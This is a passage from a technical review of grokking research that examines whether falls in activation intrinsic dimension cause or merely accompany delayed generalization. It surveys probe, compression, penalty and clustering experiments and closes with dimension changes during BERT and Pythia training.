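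Chou and colleagues call the original case spurious grokking and attribute it to the training recipe. They point out that a support vector machine easily gets close to 98% on MNIST. That comparison is too harsh, because support vector machines usually need far more than 1,000 images to do so well. The control also changed both the initial weights and the amount of data, so it doesn't show which of them damaged the encoder. But the probe results are good evidence that a delayed rise in accuracy can have different internal causes on different tasks.

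The deep networks that Fan and colleagues trained on MNIST also started with unusually large weights, so some of the changes in rank they observed could reflect recovery from a poor initialization. These runs are therefore weak evidence of what a fall in dimension means in networks trained on modular arithmetic.

### Forming the rule and removing the memorized answers

Linear probes and critical dimension measure how useful the activations are but don't identify the rule the network uses. Nanda and colleagues had already worked out the rule their transformer used for addition modulo 113, so they could track that mechanism.

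They wrote the network's scores for all pairs as a sum of waves in a and b, much as a sound can be written as a sum of pure tones. The finished network relied on five frequencies. This gave them two measures:

- The restricted loss is the network's loss when they kept only the waves that make up the rule at those five frequencies, plus a constant. It falls as the rule becomes able to give the answers by itself.
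- The excluded loss is the loss on training pairs when they removed the waves at those frequencies and kept everything else. Memorized answers should be spread thinly across all frequencies, so removing a few should hardly affect them. The excluded loss rises when the network comes to depend on the rule even for pairs that it had memorized.

The two measures divide training into three stages.

| Stage | Steps | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Validation loss |
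|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The network spent about 8,000 steps building the rule while its training and validation losses barely moved. Its performance on unseen pairs jumped later, during cleanup, when weight decay removed the remaining traces of the memorized answers. A network needs the rule to answer unseen pairs, but those traces can still make it choose the wrong answer.

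Nanda and colleagues also measured how strongly the embedding matrix and the output weights were concentrated on a few frequencies. This concentration stayed fairly flat during memorization and increased sharply during cleanup. The total size of the weights also fell faster during cleanup than during circuit formation. So the same run supports both a gradual account and a sudden one, depending on the measure.

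The three overlapping stages also occur in tasks other than addition. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), networks learning to compose elements of mathematical groups went through them and again grokked during cleanup. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, also describes gradual formation followed by cleanup.

However, researchers can calculate the two losses only after they know which frequencies the finished network uses. The losses are good for reconstructing what happened, but Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they had no general way to predict when the jump would occur.

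### How short a description the network allows

A network that memorizes has to store each answer separately, which takes more space than storing a rule. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures complexity as the size of a compressed file.

Ordinary compression doesn't work well here because trained weights contain a lot of random detail left over from initialization. The group therefore first simplified the weights by keeping only the strongest singular directions of each matrix and rounding the remaining numbers. They then compressed the result with a standard program, and searched for the smallest file whose network had a training loss within a set tolerance of the original's.

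The experiments used transformers trained on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, with six seeds. In the regularized networks, complexity rose during memorization and fell as validation accuracy rose. Networks without regularization memorized the training pairs, usually stayed complex and never generalized. The effective rank of the weights also fell during generalization in the regularized networks but stayed near its maximum in the others.

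File size shows the same rise and fall that *Less is More* and Tang and colleagues found in local intrinsic dimension, but the two measures have different weaknesses. File size doesn't depend on distances between neighboring activations, so ties and near-duplicates can't produce the pattern.

Two things make the agreement less impressive. The main results come from networks trained with an extra penalty on the effective rank of the weights, which directly pushes complexity down. The rise and fall in complexity also depends on how well the method compresses. With rounding alone, it was not clear for addition and subtraction under ordinary weight decay. Without any simplification, file sizes hardly changed during training.

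The tolerance affects the timing too. It was 1 in the main results, so a network with almost no training loss could be replaced by a simplified one that gave the right answers an average probability of only about 37%. Once the rule can predict the answers to the training pairs that well, the simplified network may no longer need most of the memorized detail, even though the original still contains it, so complexity could fall before cleanup finishes. Varying the tolerance changed the amount of complexity, but it still rose and then fell.

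*Grokking as Compression* (2023) provides evidence of an earlier, steadier decline in complexity, measured by roughly how many different linear functions are needed to describe what the network does. On addition modulo 31 and two other tasks, this number decreased steadily between memorization and generalization. On one of the tasks, combining five-digit binary numbers, it rose briefly after the network had generalized, then resumed its decline.

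### Which stage would lower the dimension?

A fall in the dimension of activations fits cleanup better than it fits circuit formation. When the rule starts to form, the activations for pairs with the same answer begin to share a component, but the irregular scatter from memorization remains. TwoNN would mostly measure that scatter at the scale of neighboring points, so the estimate could stay high or even rise. During cleanup the scatter shrinks, and the estimate can fall.

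The timing is also consistent with cleanup lowering the dimension. In the run that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, cleanup began shortly before validation accuracy rose, and in the TwoNN experiments the main fall in dimension began as accuracy started to climb. If circuit formation had lowered the dimension, most of the fall should have come during the long plateau. But these were different networks, and the restricted loss kept falling during cleanup, so the rule was still getting stronger. The fall in dimension may reflect both circuit formation and cleanup.

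Even if cleanup is the cause, it could be gradual, because accuracy and TwoNN both respond sharply to steady changes. For example, suppose the rule adds g to the score of the right answer, while leftovers from memorization add random noise with standard deviation s to the scores of all 113 answers. The network is then right about 8% of the time when g = s and about 91% of the time when g = 4s.

Suppose weight decay makes the ratio g/s grow by 0.1% at every step. The ratio takes about 9,200 steps to go from 0.01 to 100, but only about 1,400 of these to go from 1 to 4. Accuracy stays near chance for thousands of steps, then rises mostly within those 1,400 steps, about 15% of the run, even though the ratio grows at the same rate throughout. The dimension estimate can drop quickly for a similar reason, since it falls when the scatter becomes smaller than the spacing between points.

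The sharp boundary that Bi and colleagues found is between amounts of training data, so it isn't evidence of a sudden change during training. They also measured how concentrated the activations were in 50 networks trained near the boundary at each of the two largest moduli. The measurements formed a single peak at each modulus. Networks that could end up only in one of two states should have produced two clear groups, so this result doesn't support a jump between distinct states.

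### Other quantities called "dimension"

Several papers on grokking report changes in a dimension that is largely unrelated to the cloud of activations. The most confusing example is the claim that a dimension crosses 1 when a network groks.

Wang (2026), in *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, starts from the gradient, which has one number per weight showing how the loss would respond to a small change in that weight. Wang links the weights in a random graph unrelated to the network's own connections. Any weight whose gradient is in the top 10% by size passes 30% of its value to its neighbors in the graph, which can push them over the threshold too. The size of the cascade is the number of times this happens.

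Wang repeats this for networks with different numbers of weights, N, and fits the size of the largest cascade to N^D, where D is the "dimension". If D = 1, the largest cascade grows in proportion to N. On addition modulo 59, D was 1.12 before grokking and 0.92 after it, so with ten times as many weights, the largest cascade was about 13 times as large before grokking and 8 times as large after.

D describes a set of networks of different sizes rather than any single network, and its calculation doesn't use activations directly. A value of 1.12 therefore doesn't mean that activations lie near a curve. The TwoNN estimates for networks that had grokked were about 5 to 8.5.

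The direction of the change also varies by task. In Wang (2026), *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, D rose from 0.90 to 1.20 when small networks learned XOR, a function with four inputs. The networks trained on all four, so there was no validation set and no delayed generalization in the usual sense. D stayed above 1 in networks that failed to grok modular addition, so crossing 1 may be a useful sign of abrupt learning, but it is not evidence that activations compress.

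The local learning coefficient, another weight-based quantity, measures how much freedom the weights have to change before the loss gets noticeably worse. Near a solution, the volume of weight settings with loss within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε shrinks, where λ is the coefficient. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², this region is a disk whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the loss is w₁², then w₂ is free and the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2.

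Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, studied this coefficient, λ, in small networks trained on addition modulo p. They associate memorizing solutions with a higher λ and generalizing solutions with a lower one, and found that the estimated λ tracked the onset of generalization. But λ does not measure activation dimension and can be much larger. In one of their formulas, a typical solution with K hidden units has λ = K(3p − 1)/2, as long as K is not too large. With p = 97 and 100 hidden units, λ is 14,500, while the hidden activations have only 100 coordinates.

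The coefficient doesn't show whether the change is sudden either. The theory behind it explains which of two solutions is statistically preferred as the amount of data grows. Cullen and colleagues treat it as a separate question when training moves a network from one solution to the other.

The path of the weights during training can also be low-dimensional. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, recorded the attention weights of transformers every 100 steps and found that a single direction captured 68–83% of the variance along the path. The points in this calculation are the weights at different moments in training, not the network's responses to different inputs, as in the activation experiments.

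A high percentage is less remarkable than it sounds, because even a random walk in a space with very many dimensions puts about 61% of its variance in one direction. Xu compared the paths with random walks and found them more concentrated than chance would explain. But even on a fairly straight path, the weights could move steadily or cover most of the distance at the jump.

### What a fall in dimension still implies

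When the last-layer dimension falls, the encoder must have changed, because the readout has no effect on those activations. This rules out the simplest version of the two-speed account, in which the encoder has stopped changing and only the readout is still learning. The encoder must also have done more than shrink the activations uniformly, since TwoNN uses only ratios of distances.

In the best-understood case, much of the rule had formed thousands of training steps before the intrinsic dimension fell, so the fall doesn't show that the rule formed at that moment. It also doesn't show that the change was sudden, because steadily shrinking scatter in the activations could give the same curve.

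Researchers could test this last possibility by repeating the TwoNN estimate with different sample sizes. Points in a larger sample are closer together, so steadily shrinking scatter would take longer to drop below the spacing between them, and the estimated dimension would fall later. In a five-dimensional cloud, ten times as many points reduce the spacing by about 37%, which would delay the fall by about 460 steps if the scatter shrinks by 0.1% per step. If the reorganization were sudden, the dimension would fall at the same step for every sample size. To see the difference, researchers would need checkpoints much closer together than the 500 steps that Tang and colleagues used.

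## Experiments that change the dimension to see whether accuracy follows

The fall in dimension might help a network generalize, generalization might cause the fall, or weight decay might cause both. Better timing data could not show which explanation is right. Even if the dimension fell before accuracy jumped, the fall could be a side effect of a rule that was forming but was not yet strong enough to determine the network's answers. If part of the fall came after the jump, as Truong found for the embedding matrix, that part can't have caused the jump, but an earlier part might have.

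Changing the dimension directly is a better test, but its effect is hard to isolate. A penalty on dimension usually changes the size of the activations or weights too, and that size also affects when a network groks.

### A penalty on variance outside the leading directions

Kazanskii added a penalty to the training loss that discourages activations from spreading along many directions. Let μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … ≥ μ_d be the variances along the principal directions of a hidden layer with d coordinates. For a target dimension d\*, the penalty is the sum of all but the d\* largest:

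penalty = μ_(d\*+1) + μ_(d\*+2) + … + μ_d.

With 128 coordinates and d\* = 16, the activations can vary freely along 16 directions, but any variance along the other 112 adds to the loss. The full training loss is the ordinary loss plus λ(t) times the sum of the penalties over the hidden layers.

The factor λ(t) is zero at first, so that the network can fit its training pairs. It then rises smoothly to its final value, λ_max:

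λ(t) = λ_max × (1 − cos(πq)) / 2,

where q goes from 0 to 1 during the ramp. In the main experiments on addition, the ramp began at step 2,000, lasted 333 steps and ended at λ_max = 1.

Kazanskii tested the penalty on addition and division modulo 97 and on composing permutations of five objects, using 30% of the pairs for training. The split was the same in every run, so different seeds changed only the initial weights. Each untreated average comes from five seeds.

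| Network and task | Untreated, average steps to grokking | Best treated setting |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, addition | 362,100 | 6,900 |
| Feed-forward, division | 330,900 | 8,400 |
| Feed-forward, permutations | 300,200 | 12,800 |
| Transformer, addition | 66,400 | 33,000 |
| Transformer, division | 89,400 | 48,700 |
| Transformer, permutations | 72,600 | 48,900 |

In the averages for feed-forward networks, a run that never grokked counts as 500,000 steps, the length of the training budget. One of the five untreated runs on addition and two of the five on permutations never grokked.

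The penalty helped the feed-forward networks. With hidden layers only 32 or 64 units wide, none of the ten networks trained without the penalty grokked addition within 500,000 steps, while all ten trained with it did, after about 20,000 steps on average.

However, the 52-fold speed-up on addition depends on a slow baseline. The untreated networks had a weight decay of 0.1. Raising it to 1.0, with no penalty on dimension, cut the average time to grok from 362,100 steps to 27,200. That average is probably unrepresentative, because the standard deviation was 43,900. Four runs at about 7,600 steps and one at about 106,000 would give the same average and standard deviation. A typical network with strong weight decay may therefore have grokked about as fast as one with the penalty.

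### Tighter targets did not work better

If a low dimension helps, a lower target should help more, until it leaves too few dimensions for the solution. The network Nanda and colleagues analyzed used ten directions for modular addition, so the best target might be a little above ten. Kazanskii tried seven targets on the feed-forward network, with ten seeds each, and all 70 networks grokked addition.

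| Target dimension d\* | Average steps to grokking | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17,000 | 16,300 |
| 4 | 17,600 | 20,500 |
| 8 | 15,200 | 24,300 |
| 16 | 7,000 | 1,500 |
| 32 | 8,000 | 2,700 |
| 48 | 14,500 | 18,100 |
| 64 | 7,000 | 1,300 |

The loosest target, 64, did at least as well as any other and varied least between seeds. In a smaller comparison with five seeds, it was the fastest, taking 5,900 steps, while targets of 8, 16 and 32 took 6,600 to 6,900.

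The slower results for targets of 8 or less are harder to interpret. The solution may need at least ten directions, but a lower target also penalizes more of the variance. This makes the penalty stronger even at the same λ_max, and very strong penalties destabilized training in other runs. A fairer comparison would tune λ_max separately for each target.

During these runs, the participation ratio fell sharply when the penalty began, partly recovered, and then stayed higher in networks with looser targets. Yet validation accuracy in those networks rose in much the same way as in networks with tighter targets. So within this range, how low the dimension went made little difference to when the networks generalized.

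In the treated networks, the participation ratio fell below half its initial value after about 3,700–3,900 steps, and grokking followed 2,200–3,000 steps later. In the untreated networks, the ratio also fell below half, but grokking took another 264,000 steps, so the penalty must have done more than halve the ratio. It may have lowered the dimension further, or it may have worked through something other than dimension.

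On addition, networks took 21,900 steps on average when the penalty began at step 500, compared with 7,000 when it began at step 2,000. Kazanskii suggests that early compression disrupts useful features while they are forming. But on division, the two earliest starts gave the best averages, so the slowdown may be specific to addition or due to a few slow runs.

In transformers, the effect of penalizing high dimension depended on width. With a target of 4, the penalty roughly halved the time to grokking at width 32 but often prevented grokking in wider networks. Only two of five treated networks grokked at width 64, and only one did at width 128, while all the untreated networks of both widths grokked. Kazanskii did not retune the target for the wider networks, so a looser one might have worked.

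### Dimension or size?

A network can reduce Kazanskii's penalty by shrinking its activations, without lowering their dimension. Suppose the variances along four directions are 4, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the target is 2. The penalty is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the participation ratio is about 2.1. If the network halves all its activations, every variance falls to a quarter of its value and the penalty drops to 0.25. The participation ratio is still about 2.1, because it depends only on the relative sizes of the variances.

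Kazanskii proves that a small penalty limits the number of important directions, but the proof requires the penalized variance to be a small fraction of the total. The training loss instead uses the absolute amount of that variance, which also falls when variance shrinks in every direction.

Shrinking the activations should be easy in the transformers, because a later LayerNorm rescales them. In the feed-forward networks, LayerNorm comes just before the activations that the penalty measures, but its usual version has learned scale factors that can still shrink them.

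The penalty did change the shape of the cloud as well, since the participation ratio fell and does not depend on overall size. But if shape and size changed together, the speed-up could come from either. Any of three controls would help separate them:

- The penalty could use the fraction of variance outside the leading directions, (μ_(d\*+1) + … + μ_d) / (μ₁ + … + μ_d), which uniform shrinking leaves unchanged.
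- A target of d\* = 0 would penalize all variance, with no preference for a particular number of directions. If it worked as well as d\* = 64, the target would probably be irrelevant.
- The researcher could rescale the treated network's activations to the same overall size as those of an untreated network.

Kazanskii's appendices include tests of network width, estimating the penalty from fewer examples, and other ways to speed up grokking, but they don't include any of the three controls described above.

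An experiment by Tiwari, Chauhan and Singh (2026), in *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization*, suggests that size alone could explain much of the effect. Their penalty has no target dimension. It only pulls the length of each activation vector h toward √d:

penalty = (length of h − √d)² / d.

A feed-forward network trained on half of the pairs in addition modulo 97 grokked after 2,460 epochs (passes through the training set) with this penalty and after 15,540 with strong weight decay alone. In a transformer, the speed-up was about 1.5-fold, not far below the twofold speed-up Kazanskii found on addition.

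Tiwari and colleagues also report that the activations had an effective rank of 443 in the network with the penalty and 135 in a network that only memorized, which would mean that the network that generalized had the higher dimension. But these numbers are doubtful, because the paper describes calculating the rank from batches of 256 examples, and 256 vectors can't have a rank above 256. Unlike the entropy-based measure, theirs divides the sum of the squared singular values by the largest of them, so one very strong direction is enough to make it low.

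The speed-up doesn't depend on the rank figures. But the group calls its evidence correlational, because the penalty changed several other properties of the network.

### Separating rank from size in the weights

Researchers have separated rank from size more cleanly in weights than in activations. Ordinary weight decay multiplies all the singular values of a weight matrix by the same factor, so on its own it shrinks the matrix without changing its rank. In *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers*, Li (2026) instead subtracts the same amount from each singular value. For example, a 10% weight decay turns singular values of 10, 1 and 0.1 into 9, 0.9 and 0.09. Subtracting 0.1 from each gives 9.9, 0.9 and 0, which removes the weakest direction.

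Li tested low-rank decay on transformers that normalize the vectors used to calculate attention. In such a network, halving every entry in the matrices that produce these vectors has no effect on the output, so ordinary weight decay can't directly simplify what the matrices do. With 40% of the pairs used for training, low-rank decay brought validation accuracy on modular addition above 95% within 3,000 steps, while accuracy with ordinary weight decay was still below 50%. Under low-rank decay, a measure of the matrices' rank fell from about 35 to about 3 in the first 500 steps, well before the network generalized.

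This is better evidence that low rank helps than results from a penalty that affects both rank and size. But low-rank decay also acted on other weight matrices, whose size can matter, and Li did not report variation across seeds. Li also states that the experiments do not establish a causal link between the fall in rank and generalization. In addition, a low-rank weight matrix does not guarantee that the activations have a low intrinsic dimension.

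*Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) also supports the idea that low-rank weights can help. It found that penalties favoring sparse or low-rank weights can replace ordinary weight decay and induce grokking. But when Xu confined a transformer's weight updates to 16 directions, none of 12 networks generalized. That constraint limited how the weights could move during training, rather than how many directions the activations could use.

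### Trying to stop the fall

If low dimension helps a network generalize, keeping the dimension high should delay grokking. Truong and colleagues tried to keep it high in transformers trained on addition modulo 97. At every training step, they replaced each example's last-layer activation with a mixture of 90% of itself and 10% of another example's activation, then trained the network to give the original example's answer.

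Mixing delayed grokking from step 14,360 to step 19,420 on average (p = 0.044). A larger control combined mixing with rescaling the weights to match their overall size in untreated networks. Of the 30 networks in this control, 28 grokked, at step 22,664 on average. The researchers conclude that the delay comes from preventing the fall in spectral entropy, their measure of dimension, and not from a change in weight size.

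The weight control is useful, but mixing is a poor way to isolate the effect of dimension. It adds part of an unrelated example to every activation, which could make the rule harder to learn even if the dimension didn't change. Mixing also doesn't raise the dimension by itself. If the pairing is random, the variance along every direction becomes 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 times its original value, so each direction keeps its share of the total variance and the entropy stays the same. Any difference in entropy must come from how the network learns under mixing.

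The paper also reports that mixing kept the entropy from falling below the critical value, but all ten networks in the first experiment still grokked. Taken literally, this means the networks could generalize without reaching that value.

A better control would mix each activation with one from another pair that has the same answer, which would add similar noise without adding evidence for a wrong answer.

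### Too much compression in image classifiers

Brown and colleagues changed dimension indirectly, by varying regularization in image classifiers. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 with ten classes and CIFAR-100 with a hundred. In separate sweeps, they tried 25 values of weight decay and 16 dropout probabilities from 0.05 to 0.8. Dropout randomly sets some activations to zero during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one.

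Stronger regularization of either kind lowered the last-layer intrinsic dimension on validation images, and a lower last-layer dimension generally went with higher validation accuracy. All the networks fitted their training images perfectly, so differences in training fit can't explain this relation. But regularization has many other effects, so the sweeps don't show that the lower dimension improved accuracy.

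They also recorded the peak dimension, the highest TwoNN estimate at any layer they measured. In these networks, the peak was always at the output of the first block of layers. A higher peak and a higher ratio of peak to last-layer dimension were both associated with better validation accuracy. They interpret this to mean that a good classifier first extracts many varied features and then discards the ones it doesn't need.

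Suppose one network has a peak dimension of 60 and a last-layer dimension of 12, while a more heavily regularized one has 20 and 8. The first network has the higher ratio of peak to last-layer dimension (5 versus 2.5), so on this account it should generalize better, even though its last-layer dimension is also higher.

In the sweeps, when regularization went beyond the level that gave the best accuracy, peak dimension and validation accuracy both fell rapidly. Last-layer dimension also kept falling, while training accuracy stayed nearly perfect. A low last-layer dimension is therefore not sufficient for good generalization, even in networks that fit their training data.

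This may also help explain why very low targets did badly in Kazanskii's experiments, which applied the penalty to every hidden layer. If early layers need to keep many features, penalizing only the last layer should allow a lower target.

### The right structure or just compression?

Low dimension might matter less than what the activations have in common. To test this, Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 and assigned the training pairs to groups. An extra loss pulled the activations of pairs in the same group together and pushed different groups apart.

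Howe grouped pairs of numbers in three ways. The true groups contained pairs with the same value of a + b, such as 2 + 3 and 1 + 4. The sibling groups contained pairs with the same a − b, which is the wrong rule but requires the same kind of wave-like features. The shuffled groups were random, with the same sizes as the true ones. In a fourth condition, Howe removed the extra loss and at each step rescaled the weights to the overall size they had in the runs with true groups.

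| Training | Networks that generalized within 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10 of 10 |
| True groups | 22 of 30 |
| Sibling groups | 14 of 15 |
| Shuffled groups | 0 of 20 |
| No groups, matched weight size | 0 of 15 |

All the grouping losses train the network to form tight, well-separated clusters, but it generalized only when the groups fit the features of the solution. Shuffled groups failed, which suggests that clustering alone is not enough. The larger weights in the runs with true groups can't explain why those networks generalized, because weights matched to the same size prevented generalization under ordinary training.

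Even the true groups made generalization less reliable than ordinary training. At the strongest setting, the median speed-up was 1.25 times and the best was 2.75 times, but some networks stalled. Howe attributes the stalls to the extra loss making the weights too large. Fixing the overall weight size at a lower value removed the stalls at that setting and raised the median speed-up to 8.6 times.

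A follow-up, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (Howe, 2026), showed that ordinary training was just as fast at the best weight size, so the true groups were not responsible for most of that speed. The groups mainly made the network less sensitive to the choice of size. Each 10-unit increase above the best size made ordinary training at least 31 times slower, but made training with the true groups only 1.22 times slower.

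The follow-up also tested whether random groups fail just because a network can only memorize them. Howe grouped pairs by the tens digits of a and b, so that 23 + 41 and 28 + 45 were in the same group. This grouping is orderly and learnable but doesn't fit the wave-like features of the solution, and only one of 15 networks generalized with it.

By contrast, when the only groups were reversed pairs such as 2 + 3 and 3 + 2, all 15 networks generalized, with a median speed-up of 2.7 times. That loss directly creates the near-duplicates that lower TwoNN estimates, so it could cause both a lower estimate and earlier grokking even if dimension had no effect on generalization.

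These results are good evidence that structure matters, but they don't rule out a role for dimension. Howe did not measure the intrinsic dimension of the activations, and pushing 97 groups apart may require many directions. The shuffled groups also interfere with the task, since they pull together pairs with different answers. A more direct test would compare networks with the same measured dimension but different groupings.

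### Preventing clusters

Last-layer activations in image classifiers often cluster by class late in training, which is called neural collapse. In its ideal form, all training examples of a class have the same activation, the class averages are equally far apart, and the network assigns each input to the class with the nearest average. With ten classes, the activations shrink to ten points that span nine dimensions.

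Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, tested whether networks need this clustering to generalize. For each pair of classes, they divide the two classes' average spread by the squared distance between the class averages, then sum over all pairs. Doubling all the activations doesn't change this sum, so it avoids the problem with size in Kazanskii's penalty.

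When ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 with an extra term that rewarded high values of this measure, which indicate loose clusters, the measure rose for most of training instead of falling. Validation accuracy was still about 78%, the same as in ordinary training. The result held across three seeds.

However, a reward ten times stronger made training unstable, and one ten times weaker had almost no effect. When the group used randomly cropped and flipped images and a modified network, accuracy reached 94% but the reward no longer prevented clustering, so the test succeeded only with a fairly weak classifier.

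Loose clusters can also have a low dimension. If every class stretched out along the same line, the clustering measure would rise, but the dimension of the cloud would increase by at most one. Han and colleagues showed that tight clusters are unnecessary in this setting, but they did not estimate intrinsic dimension, so their result does not show that low dimension is also unnecessary.

On modular arithmetic, they observed clustering but did not try to prevent it. In their transformers, clusters began to tighten during memorization and tightened sharply when the models generalized. This is consistent with the idea that fitting the training pairs causes some of the clustering.

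They propose flatness as a better explanation of generalization. A solution is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the training loss, and their measure of flatness corrects for the size of the weights. When they rewarded sharp solutions, validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 60%, then recovered once they removed the reward at epoch 200. A vision transformer trained on images from 100 classes reached 38% instead of 43%.

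These results suggest that sharpness can hurt generalization, but they don't show that flatness is necessary for it, since a network with 60% accuracy on ten classes has still generalized far better than chance. Rewarding sharpness also works against the ordinary training loss, which could lower accuracy in other ways. Flatness is still a plausible confounder in experiments on dimension. In the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, for example, the solutions reached with the size penalty were much flatter than those reached without it.

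### Necessary, sufficient or helpful?

Low dimension is not sufficient for generalization. The over-regularized image classifiers had a low intrinsic dimension and generalized worse. The feed-forward network that Truong and colleagues trained on modular addition never generalized, despite its very low spectral entropy.

Nobody has shown that low dimension is necessary either. To test this, researchers would have to keep the intrinsic dimension high on a task that a network normally groks, without damaging the information the network needs to answer. Mixing activations damages that information. The neural collapse experiment prevented clustering, but it used a different task and didn't measure dimension.

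The experiments show that some penalties that lower dimension help some networks generalize sooner, but not that the lower dimension is the reason. The loosest target worked at least as well as any other, a penalty on size alone also sped up grokking, and strong weight decay may have been about as effective. Low dimension may still be helpful, and Kazanskii's speed-ups are the best evidence that it is.

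None of the experiments that intervened on grokking measured intrinsic dimension. Kazanskii and Truong's group used linear measures of activations, which may not change in the same direction as the TwoNN estimate. The most useful next experiment would penalize the fraction of variance outside the leading directions, keep weight decay and activation size fixed, and track the TwoNN estimate. If grokking came earlier only in networks whose estimate also fell earlier, that would greatly strengthen the case that low dimension helps.

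## Dimension changes at abrupt transitions in language model training

In language models, sudden gains in ability do not always come with a fall in dimension, so the link between the two does not seem to be general. In the best-documented case, intrinsic dimension rose in the middle of an abrupt improvement. In other models, some abilities improved while a dimension measure was growing and others while it was shrinking.

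### Two transitions in BERT

BERT is a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained it from three random seeds on books and Wikipedia articles, hiding 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words). They analyzed the first 300,000 steps. A language model's loss usually falls smoothly, but here it dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000, in two separate transitions.

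The first was in the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how much each word's activation draws on the other words. In "the old dog barked", for example, "old" depends grammatically on "dog". For each type of grammatical relation, the researchers picked the head whose strongest links matched it best. They calculated how often these heads linked a word to the correct word in 1,000 newspaper articles.

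The second was in grammatical ability, measured with a test called BLiMP. The test has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and the model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

They dated each transition to the step t at which the score f accelerated most, meaning the step with the largest value of

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)],

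where Δ is a fixed number of steps. Suppose grammar accuracy is 52% at step 20,000, 54% at 25,000, 66% at 30,000 and 70% at 35,000. With Δ = 5,000, the value is 12 − 2 = 10 at step 25,000 and 4 − 12 = −8 at step 30,000. The method therefore picks step 25,000, where the rapid rise begins.

In all three runs, the heads began to track syntax before grammar accuracy rose sharply. Chen and colleagues also computed TwoNN estimates throughout training, using the activation at a special marker at the start of each input. This activation is often used as a summary of the whole input.

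| Period | Heads tracking syntax | Grammar accuracy | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the first transition | Few | Low | Falls steeply |
| Between the two transitions | Sharp rise, then a plateau | Not yet rising quickly | Rises |
| After the second transition | Plateau | Rises quickly, then levels off | Declines |

The absolute values are hard to interpret because the researchers based distance on cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. If they used one minus the cosine, the distance grows with the square of the angle when the angle is small. If one neighbor's angle is 1.1 times another's, its distance is then 1.21 times as large. This doubles log m and halves the estimated dimension. The effect is about the same at every checkpoint, so it shouldn't turn a fall in dimension into a rise.

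### Why the rise in BERT matters

BERT was improving quickly between the two transitions. Its loss was dropping, and its scores after fine-tuning on other language tasks had just jumped. Its intrinsic dimension rose during this period, so dimension does not always fall when ability jumps.

The rise is probably not just an estimation error. A measure based on the size of the loss gradient, which doesn't use distances between activations, also rose sharply while the heads were learning syntax, then slowly declined. This measure doesn't track dimension, but its rise suggests that the network changed in an unusual way at that time.

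The transitions don't depend on how Chen and colleagues plotted them. They remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with continuous scores, and when they measured training progress by how far the weights had moved instead of by the number of steps.

A narrower rule could still hold, in which the dimension starts to fall when accuracy on a particular test starts to climb. In BERT, the dimension began to decline at about the step where grammar accuracy began to rise sharply, much as it fell in the grokking networks when validation accuracy started to climb. On the grammar test alone, BERT therefore fits the same pattern of a rise followed by a fall. But BERT's dimension rose while the model was getting better at language in general, whereas the grokking networks' dimension rose while they memorized their training pairs and gained little accuracy on unseen ones.

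Chen and colleagues call the period of rising dimension a memorization phase, following a theory that networks first absorb information about their inputs and then discard what is unnecessary. The curves fit that theory, but a higher dimension could equally come from new features that work on any text. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the model on passages from its training data and on similar passages outside it.

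To test whether the first transition is needed for the second, the researchers added a term to the loss that discouraged attention heads from tracking syntax. With this term, grammar accuracy was 67% after 100,000 steps, compared with 74% in ordinary training. This is good evidence that tracking syntax helps BERT learn grammar. It doesn't show that the changes in dimension helped, because the intervention targeted attention rather than dimension.

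### A fall before step 1,000 in Pythia

Pythia is a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout their training. Lee and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations at every layer of three Pythia models, with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They used sets of 10,000 artificial 17-word sentences and repeated the analysis on ordinary text from the training data.

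Intrinsic dimension fell sharply before about step 1,000. After that, the layers' dimensions diverged and were quite different by the end of training. The models' scores on tests such as answering science questions and predicting the last word of a passage also began to rise at about step 1,000.

Dimension fell first, and ability then improved as the layers spread apart, so no single direction of change describes the whole transition. This partly agrees with the BERT result, where dimension also fell steeply just before the first transition. Neither result fits a rule that dimension falls while ability rises.

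The timing is imprecise because Pythia's public checkpoints jump from step 512 to step 1,000 and then come every 1,000 steps, so a lead or lag of a few hundred steps would not be visible. A logarithmic axis makes the timing look more precise than it is, because it gives this early period a large share of the plot even though step 1,000 is less than 1% of the way through the 143,000 training steps.

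The group also repeated the measurement after randomly shuffling the words in each sentence, and the transition still appeared at about step 1,000. The early fall therefore isn't specific to sentences with grammar and meaning. The network may have been learning something that affects its response to words in any order, such as how common each word is.

### Intrinsic dimension and linear dimension in language models

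In the same experiments, Lee and colleagues compared TwoNN, a nonlinear measure, with a linear one, the number of directions needed to capture 99% of the variance. Across seven Pythia models, the linear dimension grew in proportion to the width of the network, while the TwoNN estimate hardly changed. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) also found little dependence on width. In each of six models, with widths from 768 to 2,048, the highest TwoNN estimate of any layer was about 19–22.

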